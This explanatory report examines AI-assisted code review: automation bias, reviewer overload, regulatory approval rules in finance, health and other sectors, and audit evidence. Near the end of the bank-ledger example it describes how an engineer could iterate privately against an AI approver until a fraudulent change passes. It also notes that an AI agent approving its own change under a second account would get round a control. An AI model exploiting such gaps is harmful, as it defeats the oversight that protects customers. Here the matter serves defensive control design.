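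Studies at two companies found that AI tools can make code review slower. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that pull requests at Beko took longer to close after the company introduced an AI reviewer. Meta ran a randomised trial of a tool intended to save the author work by writing a patch in response to a reviewer's comment (*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, 2025). Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code, and took longer.

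### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag.

The human reviewer could make an error of commission or an error of omission with the payment timeout. An error of commission would be approving the change because an AI reviewer commented that three seconds is safe, on the grounds that banks answer within one. The reviewer would make an error of omission if the AI reported a misspelled variable and a missing test, and the reviewer had both corrected but never asked what else uses the payment service. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent because there is no false statement for anyone to check.

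In the ChatGPT experiment, developers' errors were mainly omissions. Developers who started from a machine's review concentrated on the lines it had marked, while those who worked alone spread their comments more widely and differed more from each other. This also weakens the case for adding a second human reviewer, because two people who read the same machine comments first are likely to look in the same places and miss the same faults.

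*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment on errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice. Serafini and colleagues had 76 people use a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an insecure hashing algorithm. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame people's reliance on the advice. In a 2025 study at Saarland University, programmers working with an AI assistant asked fewer critical questions than programmers working with another person, and were more likely to accept suggestions without evaluating them.

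*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), however, found that developers adopted only 16.6 per cent of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5 per cent of those from human reviewers. This is consistent with the 89 per cent in the ChatGPT experiment, because a reviewer who keeps a machine's comment does no extra work, while an author who adopts a suggestion has to alter working code and answer for the result. Approving a change is more like keeping a comment, since it takes one click and any consequences come later.

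Reviewers may become less critical with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the period, and the AI-written ones did not get smaller. The paper attributes the pattern to habit under a growing workload. Reviewers may instead have learned which agents and tasks they could trust, or how to give agents better instructions. Data on how often the approved changes failed would separate these explanations, but the study only covers what reviewers did.

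Knowing that a machine wrote the code can also change what reviewers look at. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when the patch was labeled as automated. This works if the tests are good, but the timeout change might pass every test because the simulated banks all respond in half a second.

### When there is too much to review

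He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. If reviewers' hours stayed the same, they had about half as long for each one.

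The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these shares to a team that started with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
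| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | about 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | about 990 |

Human reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since a correct two-line change may need none. Still, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that they had no time to comment on more.

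Neither reverts nor bug fixes shortly after a merge became more common. The lost human reviews may have been preventing few failures, so that d was low. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer did. Or the harm may not appear in these measures, because He and colleagues had no data on incidents, and engineers often repair a fault with a new change rather than a revert. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about rare, expensive failures.

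Developers describe the same pressure. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Respondents compared their current reviews with the ones they did before AI-assisted coding.

| Compared with before | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain the change | 49% | 26% |
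| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

One developer said of people who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but would have broken how nearly everyone views their email. The team noticed this only after merging it. Reviewers also used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but they can no longer tell how much of it the colleague has read.

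In the survey, 78 per cent said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to try it, but the result doesn't support the idea that an AI reviewer is enough to solve the problem. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with code written by agents, and 51 per cent found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

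Managers can easily miss a shift in what human reviewers do, because the usual participation counts still look normal. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects and found similar levels of visible human participation. But many of the human comments on the AI-written pull requests were instructions to the agent. Someone who tells an agent to fix its formatting counts as a participant in the review, but hasn't necessarily judged whether the code change is safe.

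### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them stopped shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours. Press reports linked the incidents to AI-written code. Amazon denied this, but said that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

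By Amazon's account, a person made the decision and the AI only advised. Human final authority is supposed to make this arrangement safe, but it failed through an error of commission. Amazon blames systems that let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, though the advice could still have led to the mistake. Amazon has not published the advice or said whether the engineer could see where it came from, so it's impossible to judge how easy the error was to catch. An engineer who saw only a fluent recommendation would have had no reason to check it, unlike one who saw that it came from a wiki page last edited three years earlier.

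Amazon and the press also disagree about Amazon's response. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement exists, and said in a public statement that it had not introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Roytburg reports that CNBC obtained a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon may have discussed the sign-off rule and not adopted it, or the added friction may have taken some other form.

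Under such a rule, a senior engineer would have stopped the change if they remembered that the wiki was out of date, but would probably have approved it if they saw only an explanation drawn from the same wiki. The rule would also add work for the people with the least attention to spare, and it would apply to harmless AI-assisted changes as well as dangerous ones.

### Measures that make human review more effective

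Smaller changes have the broadest support. The FCA's comparison of firms and DORA's surveys both link them to fewer failures, and oversized changes were the most common complaint among the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed. The evidence is correlational, but the mechanism is plausible and keeping changes small takes little effort. Each change should still make sense by itself, so that reviewers have the context they need.

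A company could also show reviewers the machine's comments only after they have submitted their own. Tufano and colleagues suggest this so that reviewers search the whole change first, but they did not test it. It takes extra time, because reviewers will sometimes write down what the machine has already found, so a company could limit it to high-risk changes. In a milder version, the machine's comments appear only when the reviewer asks for them. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tried both an AI-led review and a question-answering assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, but it studied how developers experienced the tools rather than how many faults they missed.

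*First Come First Served* (2022) found that a file's position in a change affects how much attention reviewers give it and how well they find its defects. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) also treats file order as a factor in review quality. Many tools list files alphabetically, which could put a timeout setting after forty pages of documentation. A risk score could help even if it is too inaccurate to approve or block changes, because the tool could show the file with the highest score first.

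Review tools should hide machine output that a reviewer doesn't need. After AI patches slowed its reviewers, Meta collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen but left them visible to the code's author. A second trial found no slowdown (*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*). This is one of the few design measures that a company has tested by experiment, though Meta measured review time rather than faults found. General warnings to be careful have less support, because they failed in the MD5 experiment.

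Code authors can take on more of the review work. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors address an AI reviewer's comments before asking a colleague for review, so that the colleague starts from cleaner code and doesn't have to read the AI's comments. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers who review AI-written pull requests discuss disclosure of AI use, human checks before submission, and responsibility for the code after the merge. For the timeout, the author might have to state where the three seconds came from. If the AI suggested the value, the reviewer would then know to investigate it.

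Meta's practice of adding an expert reviewer seems worth copying for the few riskiest changes, since it produced more discussion for less than half a per cent more time, but it requires experts with time to spare. He et al. therefore recommend that companies plan review capacity along with output, set targets for the depth of reviews as well as their number, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Without that decision, reviewers with too many changes waiting will skip some anyway, as happened at their company, where people stopped reading a third of the changes.

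None of these measures shows what share of faults a company's reviewers catch. The company could find out by repeating the planted-fault experiment on its own code, with a block that stops the planted changes from reaching production. If reviewers caught 30 of 100 planted faults, d for faults of that kind would probably lie between 21 and 39 per cent. If a review costs $100 and a failure costs $40,000, the company should review changes whose chance of failing is above a threshold between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent. When it knew only that d was between 5 and 60 per cent, the threshold could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 5 per cent. Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so engineers should model them on changes that caused past incidents.

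## Approval rules in finance, health care and other regulated sectors

Banks, medical device makers and power companies have to follow rules on who assesses and approves their software changes, so they can't drop an approval step just because it catches few faults. Most of these rules are older than AI reviewers, so whether a machine may give the approval often depends on wording written with only people in mind.

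The table applies four questions to the main rules. "Not stated" means that the text neither requires the condition nor rules it out.

| Rule and whom it covers | Must someone assess the change? | Must someone approve it? | Must the approver be a person? | Must the approver be independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act: companies listed in the US | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
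| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act and its Delegated Regulation 2024/1774: financial firms | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1: businesses that handle payment cards | Yes | Yes | Only where people review the code by hand | Yes, for manual reviews; otherwise separate roles |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quality rules: makers of medical devices | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
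| EU manufacturing guidelines, Annexes 11 and 15: makers of medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Annex 15 | Not stated |
| NIST SP 800-53: US federal systems of moderate or high importance | Yes | Yes | Not stated for each change | Optional |
| NERC CIP-010-4: the more important control systems of the North American grid | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

The rules also differ in how binding they are. PCI DSS binds businesses by contract, while the medicines annexes are guidelines that inspectors apply. Regulators also publish non-binding guidance on how they interpret the rules. Auditors have their own customs, and a company that ignores those customs may fail an audit without breaking any written rule.

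### Sarbanes-Oxley and auditors' custom

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies must also get an outside auditor's opinion. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify personally that they have evaluated the controls. They are responsible for the controls as a whole, and the Act has no rule about individual software changes.

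A company's accounts depend on its software, so an auditor could not trust the sales total if anyone could alter the program that calculates it. Auditing Standard 2201, from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, allows an auditor who has tested an automated calculation once to rely on that test in later years if the calculation hasn't changed and the company's controls over program changes are effective.

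Auditors usually expect each change to a financial system to have a request, a test and an approval from someone other than the developer. They also expect developers to be unable to release their own code. A company can argue for a different control. Most US companies base their assessment on a framework from COSO, a group of accounting bodies, which allows alternatives where dividing the duties isn't practical. But the company has to convince its auditor, which may be why Meta keeps financial-reporting code out of its automated review.

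### The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to have procedures to ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified". Management must approve the change process, but the article does not specify who approves each change.

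Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 (EUR-Lex) also requires firms to have mechanisms that keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. Firms must also identify how a change could affect existing security measures, describe everyone's responsibilities, and plan how to abort or reverse a change that goes wrong. They can assess and approve emergency changes after making them.

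The main difficulty is whether the word "functions" in Article 17 can include a machine. Article 20 of the same regulation refers to "natural persons and systems", so the drafters distinguished people from machines when they wanted to. The lack of such wording in Article 17 favours the reading that a machine may approve. However, a function in EU financial law is normally a part of the organisation with its own responsibilities, such as internal audit. Under that definition, an AI tool would be equipment that a function uses.

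The second reading seems more natural, and under it the answer depends on who controls the tool. If a bank's release-control team writes the approval policy, chooses the model and can withdraw it, and the developers can't alter any of this, the team could argue that it approves changes through the tool. If the developers choose the model and write its instructions, the function that implements changes is in effect approving them.

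Ordinary peer review may also fall short of Article 17, because two engineers on one team may belong to the same function even if one wrote the change and the other approved it. A bank that relies on peer review, with or without AI, should be able to explain why the reviewer is independent.

Other articles turn practices from earlier in the pipeline into duties:

- Under Article 8 of the Act, firms must assess the risk of each major change to their infrastructure or processes. They must also map the "links and interdependencies" between their systems and update their inventories at every major change. If the payment company were a regulated firm, its unrecorded link to subscription renewals could be a compliance failure as well as a danger.
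- Article 16 of the delegated regulation requires source code reviews that cover both static testing and dynamic testing, which runs the code. Firms must test their own software this way before it reaches production. Software can do much of this work, and nothing in the article reserves it for people.
- Article 21 of the delegated regulation requires firms to avoid giving out combinations of access rights that would let someone circumvent a control. An AI agent that could write a change under one account and approve it under another would be an obvious example.

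Some small firms, including certain payment institutions, follow a simplified version of the Act.

In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, written for Malta's financial supervisor, Aquilina (2026) says firms should keep approvers and implementers separate for material changes such as a move to the cloud. Firms should also approve changes before go-live and assess the risks of new technologies such as AI. These are recommendations and add no new obligations. The paper discusses AI as a possible source of risk in a change, but not as an approver.

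### Payment cards

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Card companies founded the council and, together with banks, enforce the standard through contracts. The requirements relevant here cover code review and changes to production.

Requirement 6.2.3 covers software that a business develops for itself or commissions. The business must review it for security weaknesses before release, and a note allows the review to be manual, automated or both. For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1 adds that someone who knows secure coding and did not write the change must review it, and management must then review and approve it. The manager can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer.

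A manual review therefore takes three people. The extra conditions apply only to manual review, so a business that switches entirely to automated review avoids them. It is odd that a business can involve fewer people just when it has started to rely on a machine. The council probably had conventional scanning tools in mind, which look for known weaknesses and don't decide whether to release anything.

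Requirement 6.5.1 closes part of the gap. It applies to every change in production, including configuration, and calls for a description of the change, a record of its effect on security, testing, a way to undo it, and "documented change approval by authorized parties". The requirement does not define those parties as people. The guidance beside it refers to "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge", but businesses do not have to follow it. Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between production and earlier environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. According to the guidance, this means two people would have to collude to hide something. Very small teams can use other procedures that provide accountability.

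The PCI Security Standards Council's guidance, *AI Principles*, advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals, because the systems cannot accept responsibility. It also advises against automating the whole path from writing software to deploying it without a human in the loop. AI may inform an approval and carry out the work afterwards.

This guidance is less strict than it first appears. In its example of an AI system that selects and installs patches, the responsible person may approve each system separately or, if a risk analysis supports it, give one blanket approval. Under a blanket approval, nobody has final authority over individual patches. The council therefore seems to want someone responsible for the process, which is close to the view that approving a narrow policy can be enough.

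The wording of PCI DSS may change. *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (Bright Defense, 2026) reports that the PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on the current standard between 3 June and 20 July 2026. A clearer definition of "authorized parties" would settle most of the uncertainty.

### Medical devices

In February 2026, the FDA replaced most of its own quality rules for device makers with an international standard, ISO 13485. Under that standard, a manufacturer must determine how significantly a design change affects safety and performance. It must then review and verify the change, validate it where appropriate, and approve it before implementation. The clause on design changes does not specify who must approve them.

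The old rules were stricter on independence in one respect, because they required each formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 instead calls for representatives of the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel". Many manufacturers will probably keep the independent reviewer even though the rules no longer require one, because their own procedures already do and inspectors are used to it.

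Some changes also need approval from outside the company. For example, a manufacturer might shorten the delay before an infusion pump sounds its alarm. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to submit it to the FDA before selling the altered pump. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether the change could have such an effect, and an AI tool could help with it. Since 2022, US law has also let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes in advance. Changes within the plan need no new submission, so the arrangement resembles a standard change with the regulator as the approver.

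A medical device manufacturer that relies on an AI reviewer may also have to validate the reviewer. ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate software used in the quality system before first use and, as appropriate, after changes. If a company uses AI review to meet the review requirement, the tool probably falls under this rule, and a new version of the model might need new tests. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, recommends matching the assurance effort to the harm a failure could cause. It applies to software used in production and the quality system, while other guidance covers software inside the device.

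US rules do require a person for electronic signatures under the FDA's Part 11. Such a signature is the legal equivalent of a handwritten signature and must be unique to one individual. If a manufacturer's procedure requires a signed approval under that rule, an AI agent can't supply it.

### Medicines manufacturing

Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines for medicines, which covers computerised systems, requires companies to make changes in a controlled manner under a defined procedure. The current version dates from 2011. Annex 15, on validation, adds that companies should assess planned changes and have responsible persons or relevant functional personnel approve them. Where a computer records the release of a batch of medicine, Annex 11 allows only a Qualified Person, a named expert with legal duties, to certify the release. No similar rule limits approval of changes to the batch-release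 software to one named expert.

Annex 11 is being revised. According to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported at a conference in April that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. The 2011 text applies until the agency and the European Commission publish a new version.

Annex 22, on AI, will be entirely new. In February EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. By June the expected date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of regulators. The agency's work plan still calls for the drafting group to send a final text to the Commission by the end of 2026 (*New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*), which would be consistent with publication in early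 2027.

In critical uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patients, product quality or data integrity, the draft would permit only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It says that language models "should not be used" in these cases. A language model that reviews changes to the software for batch records might fall under that ban, even if a person approved every change. The manufacturer could argue that the model affects the product only indirectly, through a change that people then test, and the draft doesn't settle the point. The ban may not remain in the final version. Many respondents wanted a risk-based approach, and the agency held a workshop in the summer on whether the annex could allow generative AI (EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026)).

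Two other clauses in the draft are useful to any company that has people check a machine's output. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, explains that under the first, a company may test a model less if a person makes the decision, but must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. The second requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. To show this, a company would have to measure how well its people work now, which for code review means the share of faults they catch.

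Bhandari also gives an example of why checking outputs one at a time may not be enough. A client used AI to classify manufacturing problems by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of results, it found that the model had rated every problem at one site as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing plant and relied on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging. A software risk model trained on one team's code could fail in the same way when used to score another's.

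### US government systems and the power grid

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply to their systems, with more controls for more important systems. Three of the controls deal with changes to a system.

- CM-3 requires an agency to review proposed changes, approve or reject them with explicit regard to their effect on security and privacy, and record the decisions. It applies to systems of moderate and high importance. Their change-control group must include security and privacy representatives, so people must take part in the oversight. For high-importance systems, an automated mechanism must also block changes until the designated approvals arrive, which is a release gate.
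- CM-4 requires an analysis of a change's effects on security and privacy before the agency makes the change. NIST's discussion of the control assumes that staff with suitable skills do this work.
- CM-5 restricts who can make changes. An optional extra, dual authorisation, is for changes that need two qualified individuals, both accountable for the result.

Dual authorisation is the clearest requirement for a second person in any of these rules, but none of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it, so an agency that wants two people to approve changes to a tax database has to add it. Without dual authorisation, the agency could define an AI approval as one of the designated approvals under CM-3, if its security officials accepted the risk.

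The electricity industry has narrower rules. NERC sets enforceable reliability standards for the North American grid, and one of them, CIP-010-4, requires grid companies to keep a baseline record of items such as the operating system, installed software and open network ports on their more important control systems. A company must authorise and document any change that departs from the baseline. It must work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and check them afterwards. For the most important systems, it normally has to test the change first.

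The requirement doesn't specify who must authorise a change. NERC's examples of acceptable evidence include an electronic authorisation by the individual or group with authority over the change, but a company may offer other evidence. The standard does not require the approver to be someone other than the author of the change. A revised version of the standard adapts it to virtual machines, so a company should check which version is in force for its systems.

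### Whether the EU AI Act covers a review tool

Unlike the rules described so far, which regulate software changes, the EU AI Act regulates the AI tool itself. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. One listed category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres and internet exchange points.

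Most deployment-review tools would not qualify as safety components. The Act's explanatory recitals describe these as components that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as water-pressure monitors and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A tool that checks whether a new version of a cloud storage service will lose customers' files protects the service, but it doesn't directly protect the building or anyone's safety. The recitals also exclude components that serve only cybersecurity.

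Tools that review changes to safety systems are difficult to classify. Suppose a data centre lets an AI tool approve changes to the software that controls its fire alarms. The alarm controller is a safety component, while the review tool affects it only indirectly. But the definition in the 2024 Act also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, and a wrong approval could disable the alarm. The company should therefore treat the tool's classification as open. If the tool only prepares information for a person, the company might use an exemption for AI that does not materially influence a decision. A tool that approves changes by itself could hardly qualify for that exemption.

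A review tool could also become high-risk because the Act lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Some risk models use the author's record, as Meta's early regression did. Using that record to estimate the risk of a change is probably not the same as evaluating the worker, but that distinction is harder to defend if managers see engineers ranked by average risk score. Leaving out data about authors, as Prime Video did, avoids the problem.

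Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk tools to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the tool's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The company using the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article requires two people to confirm a result in remote biometric identification, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. A policy that let AI approve routine changes, with a trained person able to intervene in time, could therefore satisfy Article 14 without giving a person final authority over each change.

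Companies have until 2 December 2027 to meet the duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses described here, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties to these dates.

### A change to a bank's ledger

A hypothetical EU bank, whose shares are also listed in New York, calculates interest daily and pays it at the end of the month. An engineer changes the ledger code so that it rounds interest down to a whole cent each day instead of once a month. Before the change, an account with €1,000 at 1 per cent a year earns 2.74 cents a day, or 82 cents in 30 days. After it, the account earns 2 cents a day, or 60 cents in 30 days. Across two million such accounts, customers lose about €440,000 a month.

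A second engineer has always had to approve such changes, and the bank wants an AI reviewer to take over. This could mean that the AI reviews the code while another person still approves the release, or that the AI gives the only approval apart from the author's.

| Rule | AI reviews the code and another person approves the release | AI gives the only approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Permitted, if the controls work | No written ban, but the auditor may not accept it |
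| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Permitted, if the person's function is independent | Unsettled; very hard to defend if developers control the AI |
| PCI DSS, if the ledger can affect card data | Permitted | Unsettled under the standard, and probably contrary to the council's guidance |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |

The AI Act has little bearing on the bank's ledger, because banking isn't part of the Act's category for critical digital infrastructure. PCI DSS matters only if the ledger handles card data or could affect the security of systems that do. NIST's controls would apply if the bank ran the system for a US federal agency. The health and power rules don't apply.

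Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the interest error of €5.3 million a year might be too small to be material to the accounts. If the bank earns €2 billion a year before tax, an auditor who uses the customary starting point of 5 per cent would treat errors above about €100 million as material. But auditors judge a weak control by the errors it could let through, whether or not any have occurred. If the AI approves every kind of ledger change, the auditor has to consider much larger errors. The bank could point to other controls, such as a daily comparison of the ledger with an independent calculation, which might catch the rounding error the next morning. A US bank would also have to consider whether its supervisors' information security guidelines call for dual control and separation of duties.

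The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act is the harder case, because it applies directly to the change but doesn't specify whether the approver must be a person. The bank's lawyers could point out that rule-makers state explicitly when they require a person, as in NIST's dual authorisation, the biometric rule in the AI Act and the certification of medicines. A supervisor could answer that nobody drafting a change-approval rule a few years ago thought a machine might approve changes, so the omission doesn't show that they meant to allow it. Both arguments are reasonable, so the purpose of the rule may decide the matter.

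One purpose of separating duties is to catch mistakes, and a good AI reviewer may do this as well as a tired colleague. It might flag the disappearing fractions, or miss the error because the tests check only one day's interest in whole cents. The bank can measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes by planting faults.

Another purpose is to prevent fraud, and replacing the colleague with an AI matters more here. Suppose the engineer dropped the fractions on purpose and sent them to their own account. They would have to deceive or recruit a human approver, who might report the attempt. If an AI approves the code instead, the engineer only has to find a version that passes, and could try many without anyone else knowing, perhaps on a private copy of the same model. The bank can reduce the danger by logging every attempt and keeping the approval policy out of developers' reach, but a dishonest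 engineer would still no longer need a colleague's cooperation.

The bank's safest way to comply is to have the AI review the code and someone from an independent release team approve the change. That meets the rules, but it may not protect customers much. The stated purpose of management approval in PCI DSS is to make sure the review took place, and a manager can confirm that without looking at how the ledger rounds interest. For changes that affect balances, the bank would do better to give the approver a comparison of interest on a sample of real accounts before and after the change, so that the approver could see a drop from 82 cents to 60 without reading the code.

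If the bank still wants the AI to give the only approval, it should ask its supervisor and its auditor before changing the process. It could start with ledger changes that cannot alter a balance, such as a new label on an internal report, and enforce that limit with path rules that the developers cannot edit.

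## Records and testing that auditors need when AI takes part

A bank that lets AI take part in approving changes has to show its auditor that the approvals worked all year. Under GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), auditors of US federal agencies ask whether a control could achieve its purpose, whether the organisation has put it into operation, and whether it works consistently in practice. To answer the last question, they consider "by whom or by what means" the organisation applied the control, so the manual allows for controls applied by a machine.

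### How an auditor traces a change

Suppose the payment company releases 35,000 changes in a year. An auditor picks 25 at random and traces each one:

1. The auditor finds the request and checks that it describes the change that went live.
2. The test results must belong to the same version of the code, and any failures need an explanation.
3. The approval must come before the release, from someone who had the authority to give it and did not write the change.
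4. The release log must show that the approved version is the one that reached production.

The auditor should draw the sample of 25 from the production systems' list of releases, not from the change tickets. A change that bypassed the process may have no ticket, so a sample of tickets would miss it. Audits do find missing approvals. An audit for fiscal 2024 by the inspector general of the US General Services Administration (GSA OIG) lists a lack of approval among its findings on change control. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) recommended that the department consistently follow its procedures for testing and approving changes, and in July 2026 recorded the recommendation as not implemented.

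A small sample can miss changes that skipped approval. If 2 per cent of the company's changes did so, that is 700 changes, but a random sample of 25 would include none of them 60 per cent of the time, and a sample of 60 would include none 30 per cent of the time. Software can instead compare the full list of releases with the list of approvals, which would find all 700 if both lists are complete.

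A matching approval doesn't show that anyone read the change. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing US companies' financial controls, ranks the types of test by how much evidence they usually give. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough alone. Repeating an approval means reading the change and judging whether a competent reviewer would have accepted it. Auditors can't conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts, but a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails.

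### Testing an automated rule once

Auditors need to take a new sample of human approvals every year, because a reviewer who was careful in March may be rushed in December. A fixed rule works the same way each time, so the auditor can test it directly. If the rule requires an owner's approval for any change to the payment folder, the auditor can submit a change without that approval and confirm that the pipeline blocks it. In later years, AS 2201 lets the auditor mainly check that nobody has changed the rule, an approach called benchmarking.

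The check has to include the settings the rule depends on, such as the list of protected folders or the threshold for a risk score. A rule can also stop working without being edited. For example, if engineers move the payment code to a new folder, the rule will still apply to the old, empty one. The standard therefore requires auditors to repeat the original test from time to time but sets no interval. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes three years as the usual choice, or sooner after a significant change to the settings.

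Benchmarking suits an AI reviewer poorly, even though the reviewer is also automated, because the method works best for stable programs. The company that hosts a language model may update it at any time, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. An auditor could address this by testing the parts of the process separately.

| Part of the process | First test | Later years |
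|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | Trace a sample of changes and reread some of them | Take a new sample |
| A fixed path rule or threshold | Submit changes that should pass and others that should not | Check that the rule and its settings are the same, and retest occasionally |
| The AI reviewer's judgement | Run it on changes with known faults | Repeat the test, and also after any change to the model or prompt |

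### A record of one AI-reviewed change

To trace a change that an AI tool has reviewed, an auditor needs more than a name and a date. The next table shows an invented record for the payment timeout. In this example, the tool advised against the change, and a colleague of the author approved it anyway.

| Field | Example | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the code | Commit 7f3a9c | The approval covers this edit and not a later one |
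| Models and prompt | Review model 5.1, prompt version 14, risk model of 1 July | Which tools did the work, and whether the company had validated those versions |
| Inputs seen | The edited file, the retry code and the change request | What information the tool had, and what it lacked |
| Score and findings | Risk score 0.31; retries could charge customers twice | What the tool reported before the decision |
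| Threshold in force | A person must review any score above 0.25 | The change took the route that the policy required that day |
| Approver | Named engineer on another team, signed in with a security key | Someone other than the author made the decision |
| Reason for override | The bank refuses a second charge with the same transaction number | The approver responded to the warning, in terms that others can check |
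| Times | Review 14:02, approval 14:31, release 15:10 on 4 August | The review and approval came before the release |
| Outcome | Rolled back on 1 September after subscription renewals failed | How the decision turned out, for later tests of the tool |

The record would help explain this failure. The approver's note gives a reason that deals with double charges but doesn't mention the banks' response times, which the tool never received. The record can't show how carefully the approver read the code, since they might have spent most of the 29 minutes in a meeting.

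COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends keeping a similar record where AI affects something significant, including logs of the prompts, outputs, model version and settings. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects external auditors to refer increasingly to this guidance.

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI's output. In one of COSO's examples, AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the result using only that output. Because the company is relying on the AI, its records must meet the full evidence standards for financial reporting. If the manager repeats the matching on all the items or a sample, and documents this, lighter records may be enough. By the same reasoning, an approver who reads only the AI's findings is relying on the AI, but may not be if they also read the code.

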